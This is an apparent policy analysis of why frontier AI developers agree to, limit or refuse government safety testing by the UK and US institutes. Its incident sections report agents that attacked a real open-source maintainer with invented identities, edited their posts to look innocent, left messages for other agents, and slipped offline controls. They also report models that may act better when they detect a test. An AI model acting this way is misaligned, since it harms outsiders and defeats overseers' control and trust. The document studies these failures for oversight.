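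A company can also influence how the tests develop. Microsoft and NIST plan to work together on methods, datasets and workflows for adversarial testing. Microsoft says the purpose is better measurement, and its engineers probably know things that would improve the tests. They will also help decide what counts as a good test, which could matter a great deal if a later law makes testing compulsory.

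### Government customers

In his 2025 proposals, Lehane asked the government to reward participating companies with "glide paths" to federal contracts, including national security work. This is direct evidence that OpenAI hoped testing would lead to sales, though the evidence that it does is weaker.

Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) noted that developers were competing for government contracts while Anthropic ran its nuclear tests. A week earlier, Anthropic had partnered with Amazon's cloud business and Palantir, a large supplier of software to the US military. The timing suggests that safety testing and government sales complemented each other, but Anthropic could have pursued them for separate reasons.

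Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. At that point only Anthropic and OpenAI had announced testing agreements with the US institute. Google DeepMind and xAI signed theirs ten months later. A public testing agreement was therefore not a condition of the contracts. Testing may still have earned developers some goodwill among officials, but that is hard to observe from outside.

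### Protection from blame

If a model helps someone cause a disaster, its developer would like to show that experts had examined the model beforehand. OpenAI asked for more than that in 2025, when Lehane proposed "liability protections" for companies that took part in federal testing. NIST mentioned no such protection when it announced the May 2026 agreements. For now, a tested developer gets an argument it can make to a court or the public, and nobody knows how well it would work.

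Developers may agree to be tested partly to protect their credibility. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It then planned an independent review with METR, presumably because it expected people to believe an outsider's account more readily than its own. It may also have wanted help in finding out what went wrong, so we can't infer from the review which motive mattered more. Testing before an accident is a riskier way for a company to protect itself, because the results could later show that it had ignored a warning.

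### Founders and staff

Some people at these companies want outside testing whether or not it is profitable. Delaney and colleagues noted that reducing large-scale AI risks was an important motive for the founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. But the researchers left values out of their analysis because they thought it unclear how values would affect particular decisions, and expected that profit might matter more as the financial stakes rose.

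In a 2025 post, Anthropic urged more developers to work with the government institutes. The post is consistent with a belief in testing, but also with a wish to see rivals take on a burden that Anthropic already bears.

A founder's beliefs are not a reliable guide to how a company will act, as xAI shows. Elon Musk has called AI an existential threat since 2014 and has campaigned for stricter regulation, according to Fortune (2025). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI promised to be open about its models' capabilities and risk assessments. In July 2025 it released Grok 4 without publishing any safety testing, and it did not answer Fortune's questions about whether a report existed.

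Employees can put pressure on a company by criticizing it publicly when they leave. In September 2026 a departing researcher accused Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that the company defended itself by pointing to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its policy on when to slow development. A company with many employees who worry about catastrophe has an extra reason to keep testing, even if its executives are thinking mainly about sales.

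### Silence as bad news

Confirmation and goodwill benefit a developer only if somebody treats tested and untested models differently. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of a theory of when buyers will do this without any law.

Economists use the term "unraveling" for a process in which sellers reveal the quality of their products one after another. Each seller knows how good its product is and can prove it. A seller can withhold the proof but can't fake it. Suppose buyers know nothing about the silent sellers and treat each as average. The best of them then gets less than its product is worth, so it provides the proof. This lowers the average of the rest, which gives the next best seller a reason to do the same. The process continues until only the worst seller is silent, and buyers can infer that its product is the worst.

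*What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a furnace salesman who shows a customer a chart of one furnace's lifetime cost. A wary customer would think about the charts the salesman hasn't shown.

An example with four imaginary developers, A, B, C and D, shows how the process works and how it can fail. Buyers who knew how safe each model was would value A's model at 40, B's at 30, C's at 20 and D's at 10. A test reveals a model's true value. Buyers value an untested model at the average true value of all untested models, which is 25 if nobody takes the test.

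Suppose a test costs 2. A can get 25 by staying silent or 40 − 2 = 38 by taking the test, so it takes the test. The three remaining models have an average value of 20. B can get 30 − 2 = 28 by taking the test, so it does too, which leaves C and D with an average of 15. C can get 20 − 2 = 18, so it also takes the test. D is now alone, and buyers know that its model is worth 10. A test would leave it with 8, so it doesn't take one.

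In general, the best developer in the untested group agrees to be tested if *v* − *c* > *m*, where *v* is the value of its model, *c* is the cost of the test and *m* is the average value of the group's models, including its own. The gap *v* − *m* is 15 for A, 10 for B once A has left the group, and 5 for C once B has also left.

If the test costs 22, A would keep only 18 by submitting but 25 by staying silent, so it stays silent. The others have even less to gain from submitting, so they stay silent too. Buyers can't infer anything from a missing test because no one submits.

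Now suppose the test costs 2 again, but buyers never notice who skipped it, so they keep valuing every untested model at 25. A and B still submit, since they get 38 and 28 by doing so, and each would get only 25 otherwise. C would get 18 by submitting and 25 by skipping the test, so it skips. D also skips, and sells a model worth 10 for 25.

| Developer | True value | Test costs 2, buyers notice | Test costs 22 | Test costs 2, buyers never notice |
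|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | Submits, keeps 38 | Skips, gets 25 | Submits, keeps 38 |
| B | 30 | Submits, keeps 28 | Skips, gets 25 | Submits, keeps 28 |
| C | 20 | Submits, keeps 18 | Skips, gets 25 | Skips, gets 25 |
| D | 10 | Skips, gets 10 | Skips, gets 25 | Skips, gets 25 |

Habit can matter as well as cost. Suppose the test costs 18, so that A keeps 22 if it submits. If buyers expect nobody to submit, they value an untested model from A at 25, so A does better by not submitting. If buyers have come to expect A to submit, they assume that any untested model belongs to B, C or D and value it at 20, so A submits. Either situation can last, so a custom of testing among the leading developers could continue even if the test costs too much for the custom to have started.

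Frontier AI fits the theory badly, partly because governments don't publish all their tests, and the results they do publish aren't grades that buyers can easily compare. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) treats standardised, comparable results as a defining feature of disclosure.

A more basic difficulty is that the worst harms would often fall on people who never bought the product. A bank that uses a model to write software loses little if a stranger uses the same model to plan an attack. The bank might then value the four models at 26, 25, 25 and 24, instead of from 40 down to 10. At those values, no developer would pay even 2 for a test.

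The theory has a mixed record in other industries too. Some voluntary testing has lasted a long time. In 1894 American fire insurers set up the forerunner of Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical devices for a fee and let makers of good ones stand out. But Dranove and Jin, whose review mainly covers healthcare, education and finance, concluded that unraveling often does not happen.

An experiment points to one reason developers agree to be tested. In the game described in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), a sender could reveal or withhold a piece of information, and a receiver had to act on it. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average. A VoxEU column on the subject concluded that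 policymakers should help customers interpret silence. Buyers of frontier models get very little such feedback, since a skipped test may have no visible consequence for years.

### Who notices a missing test

The Grok 4 case gives some idea of how customers behave. The Pentagon announced xAI's contract about a week after an update caused Grok to produce racist comments and call itself "MechaHitler". That same month, xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report. Officials may have run tests they didn't publish, but Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, doubted that they had done the usual testing and risk assessment, because these typically take much longer than the four contracts did.

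Fortune reported that the safety report was missing. That September, Senator Warren's office (2025) published a letter in which Elizabeth Warren criticised Grok's lack of safety features and quoted a former Pentagon contracting official, who said that the xAI contract "came out of nowhere". But press coverage and a senator's letter can only embarrass a company, and the Pentagon had already awarded xAI the contract, worth up to $200 million.

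The press also noticed in September 2026 when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first. That case is weak evidence about customers. Ticong reported that only selected American organisations could use the model. An organisation that has just won access to a scarce product is unlikely to give it up just because AISI didn't test it first.

Investors might be more attentive, since a catastrophe could wipe out the value of their shares. Anthropic defended its testing in September as scrutiny grew ahead of a possible public share sale, so it may have had investors in mind. That is some evidence that it thinks investors care about safety testing in general, but not that they would value a company less for skipping a particular test. They would often struggle to find out that it had. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that users, investors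 and insurers can't verify what developers tell them about safety. Published information rarely lets them judge the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company left out or softened a bad result.

Brundage and colleagues propose relying on organisations with money at stake to check whether developers have been audited. Governments would write audit requirements into their purchasing rules and require developers to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. Several of the authors work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which would gain business from this, but the idea has worked elsewhere. Many American health insurers refuse to pay for treatment at hospitals that lack the industry's accreditation, according to Dranove and Jin. Hospitals therefore need accreditation even if their patients never ask about it.

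The market for frontier models is currently closest to the case in the last column of the table. Developers that expect good results have reason to submit to testing, and the others can often stay silent without losing customers.

### Why most US developers had signed by May 2026

If customers rarely punish silence, customer pressure doesn't explain why OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI all had agreements with CAISI by 5 May 2026. A likely explanation is that the government itself had started to take notice. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed as officials were growing alarmed by the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos, according to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026). Axios noted reports from the day before the announcement that the Trump administration was considering a government clearance system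 for new models.

A day is too short to negotiate an agreement, so those reports can't have caused the signatures. But companies already talking to officials probably knew what the White House was considering. For a developer that feared compulsory clearance, a voluntary agreement was an easy way to show that compulsion was unnecessary. None of the three companies has said this was its reason.

The administration also had reason to want the agreements. In July 2025 it had pledged to work with technology companies to vet their models for national security risks, and Insurance Journal described the new agreements as fulfilling that pledge. By then CAISI was also responsible for promoting American AI, which made industry more comfortable working with it than with the institute that had signed the 2024 agreements.

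Signing is also much less of a burden than testing. Haven pointed out that the announcement of the 2024 agreements gave no consequences for a company that disregarded the results. Signatures are public, and even an inattentive audience can notice which names are missing from a list of half a dozen companies, so most companies sign. Some of them may then submit their models late or not at all, because holding back one model, or handing it over three days before launch, brings no bad publicity unless somebody reveals it. The disclosure theory therefore predicts signatures better than it predicts tests.

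Pressure from Washington can't fully explain why developers agree to be tested. Microsoft announced its agreement with AISI on the same day as its American one, although Britain wasn't expected to introduce a clearance system and had no major developer of its own to protect. Google DeepMind had kept its Bletchley promise to AISI by June 2024, according to Haven, almost two years before it signed with CAISI. In those cases, the companies were probably motivated more by the help they said they wanted from government experts.

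## Why developers delay, limit or refuse testing

Developers explain why they cooperate with testers much more often than why they don't. A company that withholds a model from testers rarely announces it, so outsiders have to infer the reasons from lobbying letters, press reports and what testing requires of the company. Some of the reasons are good, and a government test that went wrong in July 2026 added another.

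### Lost time

A developer earns nothing from a finished model while waiting for test results, and a rival may launch first. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups for safety tests from months to days. A few days are enough for AISI's automated tests but not for its most thorough testing, which takes several weeks.

Short tests are especially bad at catching what a model does over a long task. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before using its agents more widely inside the company. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, while staff were using the model under monitoring. The institute, a think tank, concludes that pre-deployment tests are still necessary but that developers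 should rely more on staged releases and live monitoring. A developer in a hurry could cite this conclusion as a reason to skip a long test. But outsiders need the developer's permission to see its monitoring results, just as they do to test the model.

The best way to address developers' complaints about time is to start testing earlier. Starting in May 2025, OpenAI let AISI probe prototypes of its biological safeguards, strengthened them in response, and had AISI test them again. These rounds continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, with meetings about once a week. Testing during development doesn't have to delay a launch much, although testers should still repeat the most important tests on the final version.

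Starting tests early doesn't remove the competitive pressure to launch. A developer that waits three weeks for results may lose customers to one that doesn't, although none would fall behind if they all waited. A voluntary system can't solve this, because the company most eager to launch is free not to wait.

### Leaks

A developer has to protect both the model's weights and the knowledge of how to build it. The weights are easier to protect, because testers usually run the model on the developer's own systems and the weights never leave the company. But a version without safeguards is dangerous even if nobody can copy it, because anyone who stole a tester's login could use a model that refuses almost nothing.

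The usual way to protect sensitive information during testing is to control who can see it. The Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, calls for evaluations backed by secure access for independent third parties (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). CAISI's use of classified facilities is one example. When AISI and Anthropic studied transcripts of a model's behaviour together in 2026, they agreed that a small number of researchers at each organisation could read the full text, while a larger group got copies with the sensitive information removed (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*).

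Documents are easier to protect than know-how, because a tester who has learned how a company trains its models can't forget it. The think tank CEPA says AISI has good relations with developers partly because it hired people from Google DeepMind and other leading companies. Those people understand what they are testing, but a rival might hire them next. Confidentiality agreements reduce this risk but don't remove it, so a developer has better reason to withhold its training methods than to withhold the model.

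### Findings that could reach a court

Developers may also be wary of testing because the results could be used against them in court. If a tester warns a developer in writing that its model's safeguards are weak, the developer launches anyway, and a criminal exploits the weakness, the victims' lawyers could use the report to prove that the company knew. A cautious company lawyer might therefore prefer that nobody wrote it. Developers don't discuss this worry publicly, but OpenAI's 2025 request for liability protection in return for testing suggests that the company had thought about it.

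A legal safe harbour protects someone from liability if they meet certain conditions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested, recommended safe harbours for third-party evaluators. These would protect the tester, for example from a lawsuit by a company whose product they had tested without permission. They would make it easier to test models that are already public, but they would do little for a developer that fears its own test results.

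A legislature could protect developers by barring plaintiffs from using a test report against a company that fixed the reported flaw within a set time. Without that condition, a company could ignore the warning and still be safer in court than before the test. Refusing the test isn't a reliable legal defence, since a court might ask why the company turned down free expert help from a government.

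### Bad results

Evaluators nearly always find problems. AISI's staff have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested, according to a New York Times report on the institute. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards of 22 models, and more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. AISI did not name them, and at that point it had published detailed evaluations of only two named models, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

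Anonymity makes it easier for a developer to agree to a test, but it also removes most of the commercial reward for doing well, because buyers can't tell which of the 22 models had the best safeguards. Both sides would be better off if the developer had time to repair a flaw and then published the flaw and the repair together, as OpenAI did with the two flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. If every model has flaws, a company can advertise that it fixes them quickly.

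AISI does name the models in its 2026 hacking evaluations. Developers may mind this less because a report that a model is better at hacking than any other a government has tested is alarming but also advertises its capability. A report that the same model gave instructions for making anthrax has no such benefit. This would make developers more willing to see capability results published than safeguard results, even though customers probably need the safeguard results more.

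### Many institutes, many tests

The UK's institute was the first of many. CEPA lists the UK, the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia as founding members of an international network of institutes launched in 2024. Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since set up institutes. If all 14 tested each new model for a week, one after another, the tests would take more than three months. Each institute would also be another place from which a version without safeguards could leak.

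The CEPA article, whose author held a Google policy fellowship, warns that companies could face overlapping tests with conflicting standards. According to Raconteur, OpenAI and Anthropic both submitted models to AISI but similarly objected that its methods and CAISI's were not standardised.

So far, though, few institutes get access to unreleased models. AISI was the only government body outside the US to test Mythos Preview in April 2026. Most of the others struggle to get any access, so duplicate testing is more a reason to plan ahead than an explanation of why developers resist today.

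The standard remedy is recognition, where one institute runs a test and the others accept the result. Britain and the US came close to this in 2024, when they jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Bommasani and colleagues likewise urge American states to harmonise their rules to reduce the burden on developers. Recognition requires institutes to agree on details such as the model version, the tools it may use and how long it may work. Mythos Preview's performance was still improving when it reached AISI's token limit, so an institute with a lower limit would have reported weaker hacking ability.

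Some governments will want their own tests. CEPA notes that many don't want to depend on companies' claims or on classified American assessments. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, doubts that any single outside evaluator could set global standards. If every government relied on one institute, its mistakes would also affect them all. The most practical arrangement is probably for institutes to share routine tests and keep separate only those that depend on national secrets.

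### Partial cooperation

An outright refusal attracts attention, as Meta found in 2025 when it declined to sign the EU's code of practice. A developer can avoid that attention by agreeing to a test and then giving the testers less than they need.

The simplest way to limit testing is to hand over the model late, or to hand over an earlier, weaker version. Versions can differ greatly in ability. AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview, and only the newer one solved the Cooling Tower range. Developers may do either in good faith, because engineers often work on a model until just before launch and the final version may not exist in time for a thorough test. Testers can at least publish which version they had and when they got it, so readers know how far to trust the result.

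A developer can also let testers send prompts through an external interface and see only the model's responses. Testers can then learn whether a model can complete a task, but often not why it behaved as it did. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and developers often show outsiders only a summary. AISI's first analysis of the July 2026 security incident relied at least partly on such a summary, according to The Record. For a later investigation, AISI had the full chain of thought of every model it analysed. This let Järviniemi and colleagues count how often each model considered real-world harm in the runs where it went ahead with an attack. The figure ranged from 11% to 57%.

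Information about training is harder to get. The same investigation found that Mythos 5 often described an attack as harmful when asked about it, yet carried it out while working on its task. The researchers suspected that Anthropic's alignment training had carried over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks. They did not settle this because doing so would have required detailed information about the training process.

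Finally, a developer can restrict what testers publish, either by forbidding publication or by reserving the right to remove passages. Under such terms, testers can still help the developer fix its model, but customers and legislators learn little from the test.

Sometimes a government asks developers to delay testing by another country's evaluators. In September 2026, The Indian Express reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them.

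### The July 2026 incident at AISI

On the morning of 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The staff running the test began checking within minutes and found that an AI agent had proposed a malicious change to the code of a real open-source project unrelated to the test. AISI declared a security incident, ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, according to its *Incident Report*. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reported that AISI disabled all users' access to the models it had been testing later that day and briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

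The agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had run this test 122 times with seven models, on one existing range and one new one. In 10 runs, agents went outside the test and acted against real people and organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
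| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent between 25 and 28 July. It invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer, tried to get other people and their AI coding assistants to run harmful code, and altered its earlier posts to look innocent when someone challenged it. One agent also left public messages for other agents working on the same task, and some of those agents later reused its accounts. The attack on the project failed, but AISI admitted that in several cases human vigilance alone had stopped the agents, and only narrowly.

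AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so that they could download tools as a real attacker would, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. The agents therefore did not break out of a sealed environment. AISI had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because it didn't think models with alignment training needed that instruction. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without exceeding its scope. The prompt can't explain every case, since some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed.

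AISI accepted much of the blame. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It had no system for monitoring the agents as they worked, and its general security system detected the problem only after three days. AISI has since stopped granting internet access by default in its cyber tests. It also said it would introduce live monitoring and check that agents could solve each task by the intended route.

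### The October findings

On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations into whether Mythos 5 had attacked real people because it mistook them for part of the simulation.

Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI replayed the incident offline. An agent on a long task periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers stopped Mythos 5 just before it submitted the malicious code, then added up to 16 pieces of information to its summary suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when they let it continue the task, it attacked in every run they observed, even with all 16 additions. They then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

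The researchers suspect "motivated reasoning", in which a model reasons toward the conclusion that whatever helps with the task must be allowed. Mythos 5 had weak reasons for calling the maintainer simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file written for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants.

Anthropic's replays gave similar results. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. When researchers edited the model's notes before the attack to warn that it could harm real people, the rate fell from 83% to 13%, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026). AISI got a similar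 rate, 12%, with its instruction not to attack, although the experiments differed. Once an attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in only 2% of replays, or 5% when researchers showed it explicit evidence that its targets were real.

AISI and the model were both at fault. A clear instruction at the start would probably have prevented most of the attacks, and AISI had not given one. But an agent that disobeys such an instruction about one time in eight is still not safe to leave alone with an internet connection.

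Mythos 5 was not the only model with the problem. AISI ran the replay on seven models, and six often attacked after describing the attack as harmful, although for three of those the gap was not clear when researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. One of the six was Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had withheld from AISI before its release in September. Earlier testing might have revealed the problem before any customer had the model.

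The seventh model, Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between AISI and Anthropic over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they could tell they were being tested. AISI's researchers think awareness of the test may explain part of the improvement. If so, the model might behave worse in ordinary use than in the replay. Testers could more easily separate the two explanations if they knew how Anthropic had trained the model.

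### Irregular and other test environments

On 4 August, the day AISI published its incident report, OpenAI disclosed a similar case at Irregular, a private company that tests OpenAI's models for hacking ability. Irregular had built a simulated company for a model to attack. The environment was supposed to be cut off from the internet, but a configuration error left it connected, and the fictional company shared its name with a real web domain. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), the model mistook the real website for its target and broke into it.

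A source gave a slightly different explanation in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*. According to the source, the environment had internet access to make the tests realistic, but the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so they had different expectations of how the test would run. If that is right, better software wouldn't have been enough, because the test also needed a written rule on whether the model was allowed online.

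Other developers had the same trouble. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cyber test runs and found the three break-ins it reported in July. In each case a Claude model had reached the internet from a third-party test environment, according to The Indian Express. Kumari reports that Meta said an outside tester's mistake had let its Muse Spark 1.1 model alter a real website's database. Before a test begins, Meta now requires independent confirmation that the test environment is isolated.

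Developers' own tests have failed too. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, during an internal evaluation in July, the company's models got around the controls meant to keep them offline and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In one respect this was worse than AISI's incident, because OpenAI's models defeated controls of a kind that AISI had never put in place.

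### What developers and evaluators can fairly ask of each other

These incidents give developers good reason to be careful about whom they trust with a model that has no safeguards, because the press will name the model even if the tester made the mistake. Before handing one over, a developer can reasonably ask for proof that the environment is isolated, for live monitoring, and for written limits on what the model may do. The contract could also settle who pays if the model damages somebody's systems. AISI now seems to accept the principle behind most of these measures. In its October summary, AISI (2026) said that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

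These incidents are a poor reason to refuse outside testing altogether. A developer that kept its models away from AISI and Irregular would still have to test their hacking ability in-house, and OpenAI's experience shows that this can go just as badly. AISI also stopped its incident within an hour of the alert and published an account a week later. Most importantly, outside testing under different conditions showed Anthropic something new about its own model. Infobae reported that the company called the agent's manipulation of the maintainer a severe form of dishonesty that it had not seen in any internal evaluation.

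Evaluators have a stronger case for asking developers what they already know. Anthropic disclosed its three break-ins on 30 July, two days after AISI shut down its test. Anthropic may not have known about them much earlier, but an evaluator that hears of such incidents promptly can close the internet connection before its own agents use it. According to Kumari, around 400 scientists from 34 countries called in October for a registry of significant AI safety incidents. Evaluators would be among its most obvious users.

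Developers and government evaluators should both have a duty to share information with each other. After the incident, AISI began scanning about 40,000 samples from its past evaluations for similar behaviour, The Record reported. A developer deciding whether to send AISI its next model has good reason to ask what the scan found.

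## When the US government decides who may test

The US government can stop American developers from giving AISI their next models, even when the developers are willing. AISI is British, but most of the models it wants to test are American. The US government openly cut off access in June 2026, when it barred foreigners from two Anthropic models. It apparently cut off access again in September, through a private request to OpenAI and Anthropic.

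### The June export controls

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 blocks many requests about hacking and was open to the public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that Anthropic trusts to use its best hacking models for defence. AISI had tested both before launch, as a minister told the House of Lords a week later. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said that neither AISI nor the US government's testers had found a universal jailbreak.

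Three days after the launch, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models by "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States". The order covered even the company's foreign employees, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

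Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government acted because researchers at Amazon had found a way past the model's safeguards. The researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then found that every other model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the government took a model off the market for something attackers could already do with a cheaper one. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, though it also reported that CAISI had tested the safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

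Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also wrongly blocks ordinary coding requests more often. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, numbering more than 100 according to DW. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Glasswing's foreign members still had to wait for Mythos 5 while Anthropic discussed wider access with the government.

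In the same announcement, Anthropic promised the US government more early access to its most capable models and their safeguards. It also offered staff to work beside government testers, computing power for their research, and its misuse reports before publication. Anthropic presented these promises as an extension of nearly two years of cooperation. It did not say it was making them in exchange for lifting the controls, and it made no similar promise to AISI.

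Lutnick's wording made no exception for allied governments' testers. *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (Chatham House, 2026) counts foreign safety institutes among those that such restrictions shut out. The interruption was brief for AISI, which was using Mythos 5 again by late July in the cyber tests that went wrong. Anthropic also included AISI's cyber range results in its July report on another model, Claude Opus 5. But the episode showed that a letter from Washington could end a foreign institute's access overnight, even if the developer was content for the testing to continue.

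### Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released its next pair of models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, on 1 September. AISI could try Fable 5.1, the public version, but did not get Mythos 5.1, which was better suited to measuring hacking ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a test in which models had to exploit patched flaws in the Firefox browser. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 221 for Mythos 5.

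*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to Liam Byrne, the MP who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, and confirmed that AISI lacked access to Mythos 5.1. According to The Indian Express, de Zoete wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had the model. Anthropic's own announcement limited the model to "a set of U.S. organizations" and mentioned talks with the US government about widening access. Anthropic named three outside testers of its safeguards against hacking, all private firms: Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs and Gray Swan.

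The Financial Times described Mythos 5.1 as the first major model that a developer had kept from AISI before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. That is probably too strong, since MPs had already found in 2024 that AISI could not get some developers' models. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* makes the narrower claim that AISI had never before missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model.

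Nobody has publicly explained the decision. Anthropic gave AISI no reason, according to a Bloomberg report cited by NDTV Profit. The Financial Times quoted an unnamed government source as saying that some British officials suspected the US administration had asked Anthropic to withhold the model. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which retells the story, describes the claim as unconfirmed.

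The July incident is another possible reason. AISI had lost control of Mythos 5 agents five weeks earlier, and Anthropic had since paused some external cyber evaluations. Anthropic might not have wanted to send the same testers a stronger model so soon. That would explain why AISI didn't get the model, but not why no other organisation outside the US did. Excluding all of them looks more like the US government's preference. Officials may have asked for it, or Anthropic may have learned enough in June to guess what they wanted.

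The US was still letting Britain test some new models at that point. When IT Pro asked about Mythos 5.1, the Cabinet Office replied that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release the previous week.

### The White House request and its reversal

On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity.

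The evidence for the request is fairly good, though it comes from unnamed people. A senior US official defended the policy to Politico, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The two governments had different interests in the matter, so officials from both are unlikely to have confirmed a false story. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

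The US official also claimed that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". That seems inconsistent with AISI's pre-release tests of Mythos 5, Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The claim could still be true if the policy concerned only the order of testing, with Americans testing first and AISI testing later but still before launch.

But if AISI goes second, it may not get to test a model before launch. If US testers took the full 30 days that Trump's June order allows and the developer launched as soon as they finished, AISI would get the model on the same day as the developer's customers.

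On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times, relayed the news and noted that Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately commented. In a speech in London the next day, Narayan, the AI minister, said Britain had worked with the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. He also confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation, "including Gemini 4 Argon".

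The speech is on the record, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Gemini 4 Argon is a Google model, while the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. By saying "retain", Narayan also avoided admitting that Britain had lost anything. Ministers never confirmed a loss of access beyond Mythos 5.1.

Better evidence of a real change came later, when AISI's October study included Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 and its December results covered GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI had therefore obtained models from both companies, although the October study doesn't show that it can again get Anthropic's models before they launch. Anthropic also appears to have loosened its own limits. Its product page for the next version, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, offers the model to vetted organisations through application programmes and no longer mentions a restriction to American ones.

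### Why Washington wanted to go first

The senior US official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before companies shared the models with partners. This reasoning has some merit, because a model that can find unknown flaws in software is most dangerous before the software's owners have fixed those flaws, and each new group with access is another possible source of a leak. AISI's July incident also showed that a well-meaning tester can lose control of a model.

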